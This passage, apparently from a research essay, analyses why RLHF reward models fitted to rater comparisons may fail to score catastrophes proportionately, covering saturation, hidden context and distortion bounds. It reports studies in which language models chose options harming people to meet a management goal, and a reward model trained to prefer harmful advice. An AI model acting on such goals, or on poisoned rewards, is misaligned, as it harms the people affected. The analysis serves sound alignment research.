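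Hong and colleagues keep the gap finite in another way. Their reward model takes a few examples of people's preferences as input along with the pair it has to score, so a developer can change its standards without retraining it. It also represents its uncertainty about how often the chosen response would win with a Beta distribution, a standard type of curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. A penalty pulls this distribution towards a flat prior, in which every win rate is equally plausible. This pull gets stronger as the predicted win rate approaches 100%, whereas under the ordinary loss the force widening the gap only gets weaker.

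They prove that the loss on a single pair then has exactly one minimum, at a finite gap. With the flat prior, their result implies a gap of

log(1 + N/λ),

where N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the value they chose for their main experiments, this is 2.4 with one example and 5.1 with sixteen. The formula has no term for how bad the rejected response is. A developer could use a different prior for pairs that involve a catastrophe, and Hong and colleagues allow for priors based on extra annotations of a pair. But the size of the gap would then come from whatever information went into the prior.

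The penalty serves its intended purpose. In one test, Hong and colleagues reversed some of the preferences in the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on a matching share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model given the same kind of examples. This is evidence that the model tracks how often people hold a preference, but close to 100% of people prefer to avoid a catastrophe, whatever its severity.

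### How a saturated gap disturbs other scores

Errors in the score of a catastrophe can spread to ordinary responses. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, start from the fact that gaps between scores add up. If raters have compared A and B with a third option K but not with each other, the gap from A to B is the gap from A to K plus the gap from K to B.

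In the paper's worked example, raters prefer A to K 99% of the time and K to B only 2% of the time, so almost everyone rejects K. The reward gaps are 4.6 between A and K and −3.9 between K and B. They add up to 0.7, which implies that about 67% of raters would prefer A to B. Two reward models trained on these data might make small errors on the first pair, with one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. Their gaps between A and K are then 9.2 and 3.9. The second model predicts that raters are evenly split between A and B. The first predicts that 99.5% prefer A, according to the paper's formula, although the paper reports 96%. Errors of about one percentage point on the first pair can therefore change the prediction for A and B from an even split to near-unanimity.

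Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach unanimity. The proof covers any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the gap, so replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative normal one would not remove the problem.

To test whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time, and the second beat a third at a rate that varied from 0% to 100% across datasets. No dataset compared the first animal with the third. Small changes in the data could shift the model's learned preference probabilities from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Some of these shifts happened where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to possible biases in the language model and difficulties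 in optimisation.

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers face a trade-off. Developers can represent very strong preferences and accept less reliable predictions elsewhere, which may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. Or they can weaken the strong preferences, which may suit a general-purpose model. Weakening them makes the fit more stable by shrinking the gap between a catastrophe and everything else, so the catastrophe looks less severe. Xu and Kankanhalli also show that having raters rank three or more options at once reduces the sensitivity, at a higher cost per label. These rankings would not reveal how bad a catastrophe is if it always comes last, because its best-fitting score is still infinitely low.

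### Climbing to a catastrophe in small steps

A developer can also avoid the saturated comparison between a lost day and a gas release by using intermediate outcomes, such as the damaged pump and the minor injury. Each step is then small enough for raters to disagree about, and the gaps between neighboring outcomes add up to the full gap.

The ladder works very well for moderate gaps. If 90% of raters agree about each step, each step adds log(9), or about 2.2, so ten steps add up to a gap of 22. With 100 picks per step, the 95% margin of error on the total is about 2. If the same 1,000 picks were used to compare the bottom of the ladder directly with the top, they would probably be unanimous, and would show only that the gap is not much below 6.9.

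A ladder also makes the result depend less on the assumed noise, because it doesn't use the tails of the noise curves, where they differ most. With ten 90% steps between waiting and the release, and 73% of raters preferring a successful restart to waiting, the normal, logistic and Cauchy curves give break-even probabilities of 4.6%, 4.3% and 2.8%. With a single comparison at 99.9999% agreement, the probabilities ranged from 11.4% down to 0.0003%.

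The developer has to find the steps of the ladder, and ordinary preference datasets limit the search by pairing only replies to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason for this restriction. Without it, raters could compare dangerous advice about a chemical plant with dangerous advice about a medicine, which would help put different prompts on a common scale. Their own reason for favouring such comparisons is that replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters label them more accurately. A ladder, however, needs pairs that raters find hard to judge, so the developer would have to choose replies of similar severity rather than pair prompts at random.

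Reaching a very large gap takes an impractical number of steps. At 2.2 per step, a gap of 1,000 needs about 455 steps and a gap of 1,000,000 needs about 455,000. At 100 picks per step, the larger gap would need about 45 million picks, which would be expensive but possible to collect. Coming up with 455,000 outcomes in order of severity, each close enough to the next for one rater in ten to get the order wrong, would be much harder. Steps with 99% agreement would reduce the number to about 218,000, but each would need more picks to measure well. If raters are unanimous about any single step, the best-fitting gap for that step is infinite, and so is the total.

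A ladder is therefore most useful when the worst outcome is tens of units from ordinary ones, or when a developer wants to distinguish between grades of serious harm that a reward model would otherwise score about equally. Even a ladder that stops short of the catastrophe can raise the lower limit on the catastrophe's gap well above log n.

These calculations assume that a 90% step represents the same increase in harm everywhere on the ladder. Raters might instead judge harms by their ratio, so that 90% of them agree whenever one harm is twice as large as the other. Twenty steps would then lead from one lost day to a harm equal to about a million lost days. But a Bradley–Terry fit would still add 2.2 for each step, giving a total gap of 44. If a lost day counted as 1 on that scale, the break-even probability would be 2.2%, whereas the true ratio gives about one in a million.

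## Whether agreement among raters measures importance

The ladder, like the methods before it, starts from the share of raters who pick each option. If 90% pick one option, the gap between the two is 2.2, whatever the options are. That gap measures severity only if raters agree more when more is at stake.

Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons in which agreement among raters doesn't measure importance. In the first, the replies are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly all raters pick the better reply in both comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the same difference in reward to both pairs.

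Saturation explains part of this, because near 100% agreement the formula predicts almost the same rate for a large gap as for a huge one. But raters also agree nearly every time on some small improvements, such as avoiding a spelling error, because the error is easy to see.

### What mistakes measure

In Thurstone's model, raters' errors of perception follow a normal distribution. If the true difference between two replies is d, and the difference between a rater's two errors has a standard deviation of s, the share of raters who pick the better reply is Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. High agreement can therefore mean either that the difference is large or that raters perceive it with little error.

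Suppose avoiding a spelling error is worth 0.2 and avoiding a wrong dose of medicine is worth 100. Raters judge spelling precisely, but most know little about doses.

| Flaw in the worse reply | True difference d | Spread of errors s | Share picking the better reply | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 0.2 | 0.05 | 99.997% | 10.4 |
| Wrong dose, lay raters | 100 | 400 | 60% | 0.4 |
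| Wrong dose, doctors | 100 | 20 | 99.99997% | 15.1 |

With lay raters, the fitted gap for the spelling error is 26 times the gap for the wrong dose, although the wrong dose matters 500 times as much. Adding more lay raters would only give a more precise estimate of their 60% agreement about the dose. Having doctors label the pair instead would raise the dose gap from 0.4 to 15.1, even though the harm to the patient would be the same.

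Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts raters would pay for various improvements don't follow a logistic distribution, and they count this against the Bradley–Terry formula. This evidence is weaker than their example, because the formula restricts how judgements of a single pair vary and doesn't require the gaps for different pairs to follow any particular distribution.

### The case for reading strength from picks

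For everyday comparisons, it is often reasonable to assume that agreement among raters measures importance. Raters who compare two explanations of similar length and style will usually agree more when one is much clearer. Kaufmann and colleagues explain why an ordinary reward model can learn something about the strength of preferences from choices alone, though their own method adds signals such as response time.

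Training moves the model's predictions towards the real rates of agreement, and the network pools evidence from similar pairs. This pooling can reveal how much two replies differ in value, even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose each spelling error lowers a reply's value by a fixed amount, and each missing step lowers it by a larger fixed amount. If raters prefer two spelling errors to one missing step, but prefer one missing step to ten spelling errors, then a missing step lowers the value by between two and ten times as much as a spelling error. A network that has learned both features can apply this range to replies that nobody compared.

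Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments with artificial objects fit this explanation. In one setting, the simulated raters always picked the better object, so there were no error rates to learn from. The fitted gaps still correlated with the true ones, so the network must have learned about the sizes of the gaps by generalising across pairs. The gaps also correlated in another setting, where the raters' choices came from a model of gradually accumulating evidence instead of the Bradley–Terry formula.

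Learning the severity of a catastrophe this way requires comparisons in which many small flaws outweigh the severe one, or come close. Ten spelling errors can outweigh a missing step, but no reply contains enough spelling errors to outweigh lethal advice. The data then show only that lethal advice is worse than the worst combination of small flaws that raters saw. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

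They also argue that RLHF would struggle to produce useful policies if the gaps were arbitrary. This is good evidence about ordinary replies, which are what developers mostly train and test on. But a policy can do well on ordinary replies even if the reward model gives a badly wrong score to a catastrophe that never comes up in testing.

### When raters want different things

So far, the raters have shared one set of values and disagreed only by mistake. They may also disagree because the same reply helps some of them and harms others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns in this case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

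Their opening example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

The same thing can happen with physical harm. Suppose someone asks an assistant what to take for a headache. Reply A recommends a common painkiller at once, reply B asks about allergies first, and reply C only recommends rest. Most raters slightly prefer A because they don't have to answer a question first, but 20% of raters are allergic to the painkiller, and A would seriously harm them. The reward model receives the question and the reply, but no information about the rater's allergies.

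| Reply | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: painkiller at once | 2 | −100 | −18.4 | 0.70 |
| B: asks about allergies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| C: only rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

The last column gives each reply's average chance of beating a randomly chosen reply, with a tie against itself counting as half a win. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda counts. Here the model ranks A first, although A has by far the lowest average value. If the harm to allergic raters were −1,000,000, A's average value would fall to about −200,000, but its Borda count would still be 0.70.

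The theorem holds because, when the loss is at its lowest, each option's total predicted wins against all the others equal its actual wins. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option with more actual wins must get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited picks, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any score. The proof also covers models with a penalty on large scores.

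Hidden context doesn't always make the ranking wrong. Theorem 3.2 shows that the reward model ranks options by their average value if two conditions hold. The first is that raters' personal deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and the second is a mild technical condition. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting the first condition. The painkiller example doesn't, because A's value varies enormously between raters while B's doesn't vary at all.

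The problem can also arise when most raters prefer the option with the higher average value in every pair. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option a is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and most raters prefer a to both b and c, and b to c. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model ranks b above a. Option b's count is high because 90% of raters prefer it to c, although they value it only 1 point more.

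Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that when each pair has at most one label, training treats every comparison as a complete win or loss. They show that a reward model trained on such labels gives the highest score to an option that beats every other, if one exists. When several raters label each pair, they recommend recording only the majority's choice, which makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule, a voting rule that ranks options by how many others they beat. They consider this an improvement because the result respects majorities. For the painkiller question, their method would turn an 80% win for A into a 100% win and remove the only sign that some raters objected.

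### From values to percentiles

Proposition 3.5 shows where information about the size of the harm is lost. An option's percentile in a rater's ranking is the share of options that the rater values less than it, counting ties as half. The Borda count averages these percentiles over all raters, rather than averaging the values themselves.

Suppose the values a rater places on the options are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option worth 0 is at the 50th percentile, one worth −1 is at about the 16th, one worth −2 is at about the 2nd, and one worth −100 is practically at zero. An option therefore drops about 34 percentile points when its value falls from 0 to −1, but only about 2 when its value falls from −2 to −100, which is a fall 98 times as large.

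A percentile can't fall below zero, which limits the influence of any group. If 20% of raters would die from a reply, they can lower its Borda count by at most 0.2 compared with what it would be if they ranked it first. They would lower it as much if they merely found it the most irritating option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Percentiles limit each group's influence, which prevents a few raters with extreme views from deciding everything. But percentiles don't distinguish a fanatical dislike from a fatal allergy. They also don't prevent manipulation, since under the Borda count a rater can sometimes get a better result by misreporting a preference.

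### Why another algorithm does not help

Theorem 3.4 shows that developers cannot solve this problem in general by replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with another way of combining the picks. The proof compares two populations that choose between an option a, which is worth 0 to everyone, and an option b.

| | Value of b to half the raters | Value of b to the other half | Average value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
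| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, half the raters pick b. An algorithm that doesn't choose at random must therefore rank the options the same way for both populations, although b is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Changing −3 to −1,000,000 wouldn't change anyone's pick. Whitfill and Slocum's proof needed two prompts because it concerned trade-offs between prompts. This example needs only one pair of options, and the picks don't determine even which option is better on average.

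The raters in this proof never make mistakes about their own interests. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether mistakes would supply the missing information, as mistakes do for a single rater. They assume that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, using that rater's own values, which lie between 0 and 1, multiplied by a constant β that sets how consistently raters choose. Many choices by one rater would reveal that rater's values up to an added constant. But datasets pool choices from different raters, and a rater may supply only one.

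Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every option wins half of its comparisons. With β at 10, for example, about 4.8% of users could value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The special option is then worth 0.048 on average and each of the others 0.0095, a ratio of about five to one, but the users' picks don't show which option is special.

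The ratio arises because the logistic curve flattens. A user in the minority cares 100 times as much as one in the majority and picks the special option almost every time, 50 percentage points more often than chance. A user in the majority picks it 2.5 points less often than chance. The minority user's picks therefore get 20 times as much weight, a fifth of what the strength of their preference would justify.

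### How much average value can be lost

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 5 means that users get a fifth of what they could have had. When each user supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is very close to β/2 once β is large. At β = 10 it is 5.

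In this setting, β is the Bradley–Terry gap between the best and worst values on the scale. If an ordinary improvement has a gap of 1 and a catastrophe lies a million lower on the scale, β is about a million. The best possible guarantee is then that users get at least one 500,000th of the achievable utility, with the catastrophe counted as zero. A policy that nearly always caused the catastrophe could satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee gives almost no protection when the catastrophe falls on a minority, although no sensible method would choose an outcome that every user rejects.

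RLHF can do worse than this limit. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β when nothing constrains how far the policy moves from its starting model, and can grow exponentially with β when something does. In a version of the proof's example with β at 10, almost all users value option c at 1, option a at 0.1 and option b at 0, while two users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two options at 0. On average, a is worth about 500 times as much as b. But almost every comparison involves c, which nearly always wins. Because of those two users, b beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a beats c about 2.2 times, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model hardly ever produces c, the constrained policy is left with a and b, and it produces b.

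This example needs c to be more than 20,000 times as common in the comparisons as a or b, while the starting model almost never produces it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They find that distortion under RLHF with clipped rewards grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate up to a constant factor, when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's replies. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

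Raters often compare replies sampled from the starting model, so the exponential case may be rare in practice. But a loss proportional to β is moderate only when the range of values is moderate, and a catastrophe makes that range enormous. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any allowed rival, always achieves the best possible guarantee, but even that guarantee weakens in proportion to β.

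Distortion describes the average user, so it doesn't identify who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss arises between participants or groups. It also cites a result by Shirali and colleagues that pooling everyone's picks gives a different answer from averaging individual choice probabilities, and that the difference depends on how widely preferences are spread.

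### Scoring the disagreement

Since comparisons can't reveal the average value in general, Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect where hidden context matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model output a distribution of scores for each reply. One version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. Its loss, when raters chose A over B, is

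−log Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)).

Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. In both versions, a wide distribution suggests that raters judged the reply by different standards. A cautious developer can rank replies by a low quantile, such as the 1st percentile, which lowers the rank of replies with wide distributions.

They tested this in 2023 on Llama-2-7B, a small language model by current standards, with a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had labelled half of the data for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. At first, the reward models could use the prompt to identify which standard applied, because most of the harmful requests were in one half. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the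 time.

The test used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
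| Normal distribution, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, both, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, both, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of labels preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of the pairs. Both versions that learned a distribution did slightly worse until the researchers used the low quantile. The best result was 13.4%, or 25 mistaken pairs instead of 47, but helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points. The researchers only compared scores and did not train a chatbot on them. They had also mixed the two standards on purpose, so the test shows that the method can find a conflict between standards when the conflict is strong.

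In the painkiller example, a low quantile could correct the ranking, since the 1% mark for reply A would fall among the allergic raters. But the raters' picks don't record their allergies or the size of the harm. If A only annoyed the same 20% of raters, the picks would be identical, and so would the fitted distribution. A developer who used the quantile would then avoid A because of a mild annoyance. A harm to one rater in 1,000 could lie below the 1% mark and have no effect on the ranking. And when every rater rejects a gas release, they don't disagree, so the width of the distribution doesn't indicate how bad the release is.

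## What reward models say about extreme outcomes they rarely saw

In the example so far, the comparisons included the gas release, and raters rejected it every time. Real preference data rarely include such an outcome. When a policy produces one, the reward model still outputs a score, which depends on what the network learned from other material.

### What the datasets contain

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a test for reward models from two public datasets. HelpSteer rates each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and helpfulness. For helpfulness, 42% of the replies have the top rating and 8% the lowest. Huo and colleagues also took 12,215 training examples and 1,000 test examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, which rates the harm of each reply from 0 to 3. The top harm level includes large-scale casualties.

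Both datasets consist of prompts and written replies, with no record of what happened after somebody acted on a reply. In a typical comparison from Huo and colleagues' paper, about the function of mitochondria, a reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long, mistaken one.

More comparisons of this kind wouldn't show how bad a catastrophe is. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied two open reward models that their developers had trained on 26 million curated pairs. Even 26 million unanimous rejections of a gas release would only rule out reward gaps well below 17.

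### Harmful text and harmful actions

A reward model trained on comparisons between chatbot replies can learn to give a low score to instructions for growing a deadly virus, which could help someone cause a catastrophe. It may also give a low score to a thriller in which such a virus kills millions, because the thriller uses similar words, even though it harms nobody. An agent's command to open a valve may cause a catastrophe directly, but it contains no alarming words and looks like thousands of harmless commands, so the model may not learn from those comparisons to give it a low score.

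A developer also can't simply use the score of a dangerous text as the score of the disaster. A sensible score for the instructions would already account for the chance that nobody uses them, but the break-even formula requires the value of the release itself.

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives language models scenarios with a management goal, such as raising crop yields, and two options. One option meets the goal but harms people, and the other is safe but performs worse. In a control set, the option that meets the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects.

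| Model | Chose the safe option when people were at risk | Pursued the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

When asked directly about harm, the models made judgements that agreed with people's. Yet GPT-4o chose the harmful option more than half the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 usually protected furniture instead of pursuing its goal. A model can evidently recognise a harm without giving it proportionate weight. The size of the harm had some influence, since every model avoided harm more often when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%. But the physical harms were minor injuries and temporary illnesses, and newer models have since replaced those in the table, none of which is a reward model.

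### Whether severity reaches the score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that was already trained on a great deal of text about both pandemics and insults. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore starts with plenty of information about which events are worse than others.

This information will plausibly influence the score. Suppose raters tend to reject replies that could cause a burn, and reject those that could cause a broken leg even more often. The simplest way for the network to fit these choices may be to use an internal feature that tracks severity. A reply that could cause a pandemic would have a more extreme value on that feature, and so a lower score, even though no rater ever saw such a reply.

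However, the network could fit the same picks with a feature that only separates harmful replies from harmless ones, which would give the pandemic and the insult similar scores. A network that does use severity could also give similar scores to everything worse than a broken leg. The loss is the same in all these cases, because it depends only on the scores of replies in the training data. Which of these networks a developer gets depends on the inductive bias that Skalse and colleagues warned about.

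Huo and colleagues' test gives some evidence on whether the information remains after reward-model training. They froze each reward model and took its representation of a reply, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the reply's harm level from that list. For the best 8-billion-parameter model in their main results, the probe separated harmful from harmless replies with 90.9% accuracy, and its accuracy was 87.3% when it also had to identify minor harms. For another reward model, UltraRM-13B, the accuracies were only 54.5% and 48.0%.

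The better results show that some reward models represent degrees of harm. But the harder version of the test merged levels 2 and 3, so it didn't check whether a reward model separates large-scale casualties from the level below. The probe also learns its own weights, so it can find severity in features that don't affect the reward model's score.

Huo and colleagues also used the representations to decide when to trust a score. They grouped familiar replies into clusters and, during policy training, discarded any reply whose representation was too far from every cluster. The resulting chatbot won 62.5% of its comparisons against the starting model, versus 57.3% under ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of replies at random. This precaution is sensible for ordinary training, but if an unfamiliar reply leads to a catastrophe, discarding it means the chatbot receives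 no penalty for it.

### How low the scores go

Puri and Prakash measured the scores directly. They had a language model write 799 pairs of replies to requests for advice, with one sound reply and one plausible but harmful reply in each pair. In a similar example from their training data, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound reply tells the parent to have the child seen that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry to a hospital.

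One of the reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored the sound reply higher in all 799 pairs, by an average of 37.06. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size predicts that about one rater in 10^16 would choose the harmful reply. No dataset is large enough to check that prediction, so the number comes from how the network combines its features, not from a measured rate of disagreement.

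The gaps weren't clearly larger when the stakes were higher. Of the eight kinds of advice, relationships had the largest average gap and home and DIY safety the smallest, even though bad DIY advice can kill. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because Puri and Prakash did not rate the severity of each item and the gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.3.

The control experiment is more informative. It further trained the reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical replies. Both replies in each pair were sound, and the politer one was labelled as better, so the labels did not concern harm.

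| Kind of advice | Average gap before | Average gap after politeness training |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 43.55 | 4.34 |
| Technology and security | 39.62 | 3.91 |
| Medical | 35.93 | 2.00 |
| Home and DIY safety | 30.96 | 2.03 |
| All eight kinds | 37.06 | 2.98 |

After a small amount of training on manners, the reward model still preferred the sound reply in 90.5% of pairs, so the order mostly stayed the same. But the medical gap shrank 18-fold and the relationships gap 10-fold, so the relationships gap went from 1.2 to 2.2 times the size of the medical gap. This change in the relative sizes of harms also changed the break-even probabilities, which would have stayed the same if every gap had shrunk by the same factor.

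A developer who checks only rankings could miss such changes. In a separate experiment, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. It then preferred harmful advice in well over 80% of the 799 pairs, yet its overall accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell by only about five percentage points. Both reward models came from the same laboratory, and the pairs contained no mass-casualty events. The researchers didn't train a policy on the altered scores.

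Their measurements of the network suggest a limit on how low its scores can go. The score is the length of the last layer's weight vector, times the length of the reply's representation, times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector has a length of about 0.99. The angle averages 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice, so a gap of 37.06 between their scores implies a representation about 145 long. The angles and gap after politeness training imply the same length, as expected, because Llama models rescale their representations before the last layer.

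If the representation of a catastrophe also has a length of about 145, its score can't fall below about −143, which it would reach if the representation pointed directly away from the weights. Sound advice scores about 30 on average, so the catastrophe could score at most 173 below it. That is less than five times the gap between sound advice and ordinary harmful advice. A lower score would need far larger weights or inputs.

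Few score ranges have been published for other reward models. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a small study, reports scores that typically ran from −10 to 3, with harmful replies below −4 and harmless ones around −2 to 1. On that scale, if a catastrophe scored −10, a safe action −0.5 and a successful risky action 3, the risky action would break even with the safe one at a 27% probability of catastrophe.

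### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Other researchers have asked language models directly about extreme outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these events, asked which event in each pair the model would prefer, and fitted a Thurstone model to the answers. Their procedure favoured pairs with similar fitted utilities, so the comparisons formed something like the ladder of small steps described earlier.

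Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal representations. A reward model built from such a network may therefore start with a good ordering of events from trivial to catastrophic.

The evidence about size is weaker. The fitted utilities ran from about −3 to 3. Suppose the asteroid had a utility of −3, receiving $10 had a utility of 0, and receiving $500,000 had a utility of 1. An agent that maximised expected utility would give up a certain $10 for a gamble with a 76% chance of $500,000 and a 24% chance of the asteroid.

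Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities are cardinal. They asked the models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The two were closer in larger models. This supports treating the utilities as cardinal for ordinary stakes and sizeable probabilities. The test would be hard to extend to catastrophes, because on a scale six units wide, a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome can change the average by at most 0.006.

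They also asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as numbers of lives, and found that the utilities often fitted the curve

U(N) = a × log(N) + b.

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 matters as much as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Suppose the same curve held for deaths, and an agent had to choose between ten certain deaths and a gamble that would usually cause one death but might cause a million. The agent would accept the gamble if the chance of a million deaths were below 1 in 6. An agent that counted every death equally would accept it only if that chance were below about 1 in 111,000.

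The quantities themselves might provide cardinal information. Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to calculate exchange rates, and for GPT-4o they found a rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. In principle, the same method could express a pandemic as a number of minor injuries, but that number grows exponentially with the fitted utility. If a is 0.5, an error of 1 in the pandemic's utility changes the number of injuries by a factor of 7.4.

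Exchange rates also shift with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models. The models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, and at the 90th percentile it was 22 times.

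World events, which included nuclear war and mass extinction, had the most stable ranks of the six groups. But their exchange rates, measured against the utility of gaining $1 million, varied more than those of human lives, animals or the AI's own interests. The models consistently ranked nuclear war near the bottom, but how far it was from the other outcomes varied more.

High accuracy in predicting choices doesn't remove this problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but those predictions mainly test whether the utilities rank outcomes correctly. The paper's main claim is that such utilities often fail to carry over into behaviour, which is a further reason not to treat them as the quantities a model acts on.

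Asking for numbers directly hasn't produced a stable scale either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a traveller or tenant to six language models and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also asked what price difference would make the person indifferent between two options. If a model answers that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, its answer to the second question should be $100. The two sets of answers showed large, persistent disagreements. Ford and colleagues note that ranking options consistently doesn't guarantee consistent dollar amounts.

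In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. For the nine post-trained models, the ratings grew in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. If that pattern continued, a loss 1,000 times as large would be rated at most 13 times as bad, and only 7% worse by some models. Small sums of money are very different from deaths, and diminishing sensitivity to money is common in people too, so this shows only that a model can order amounts correctly while severely compressing the differences between them.

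Mazeika and colleagues fitted these utilities to a language model's own choices between events, and they warn against confusing them with a reward model's scores. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between replies. That training may strengthen or weaken the language model's ordering of events, or make no use of it. Even if the original model had perfect cardinal utilities, we still wouldn't know how the reward model's last layer uses them.

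### A test of the ratio

None of these studies compares the gap a reward model assigns to a catastrophe with the gap it assigns to an ordinary error, and a limited search of arXiv found no others that do. This comparison would require no new raters and, at first, no training.

A researcher could write several versions of the plant agent's report that differ only in the result of the restart: a lost day, a damaged pump, a minor injury, one death, a hundred deaths, a million deaths. The researcher would then subtract the reward model's score for each version from its score for a report of a successful restart. Dividing the gap for a million deaths by the gap for a lost day gives the missing ratio. If the gaps are plotted against the number of deaths, with both axes logarithmic, a slope of 1 means that the gap is proportional to the number of deaths, and a slope of 0 means that the gap is the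 same however many people die.

The Llama-based reward model's gaps would almost certainly not be proportional to the number of deaths over that whole range. If its largest possible gap is about 173, a proportional gap for one death would be about 0.0002.

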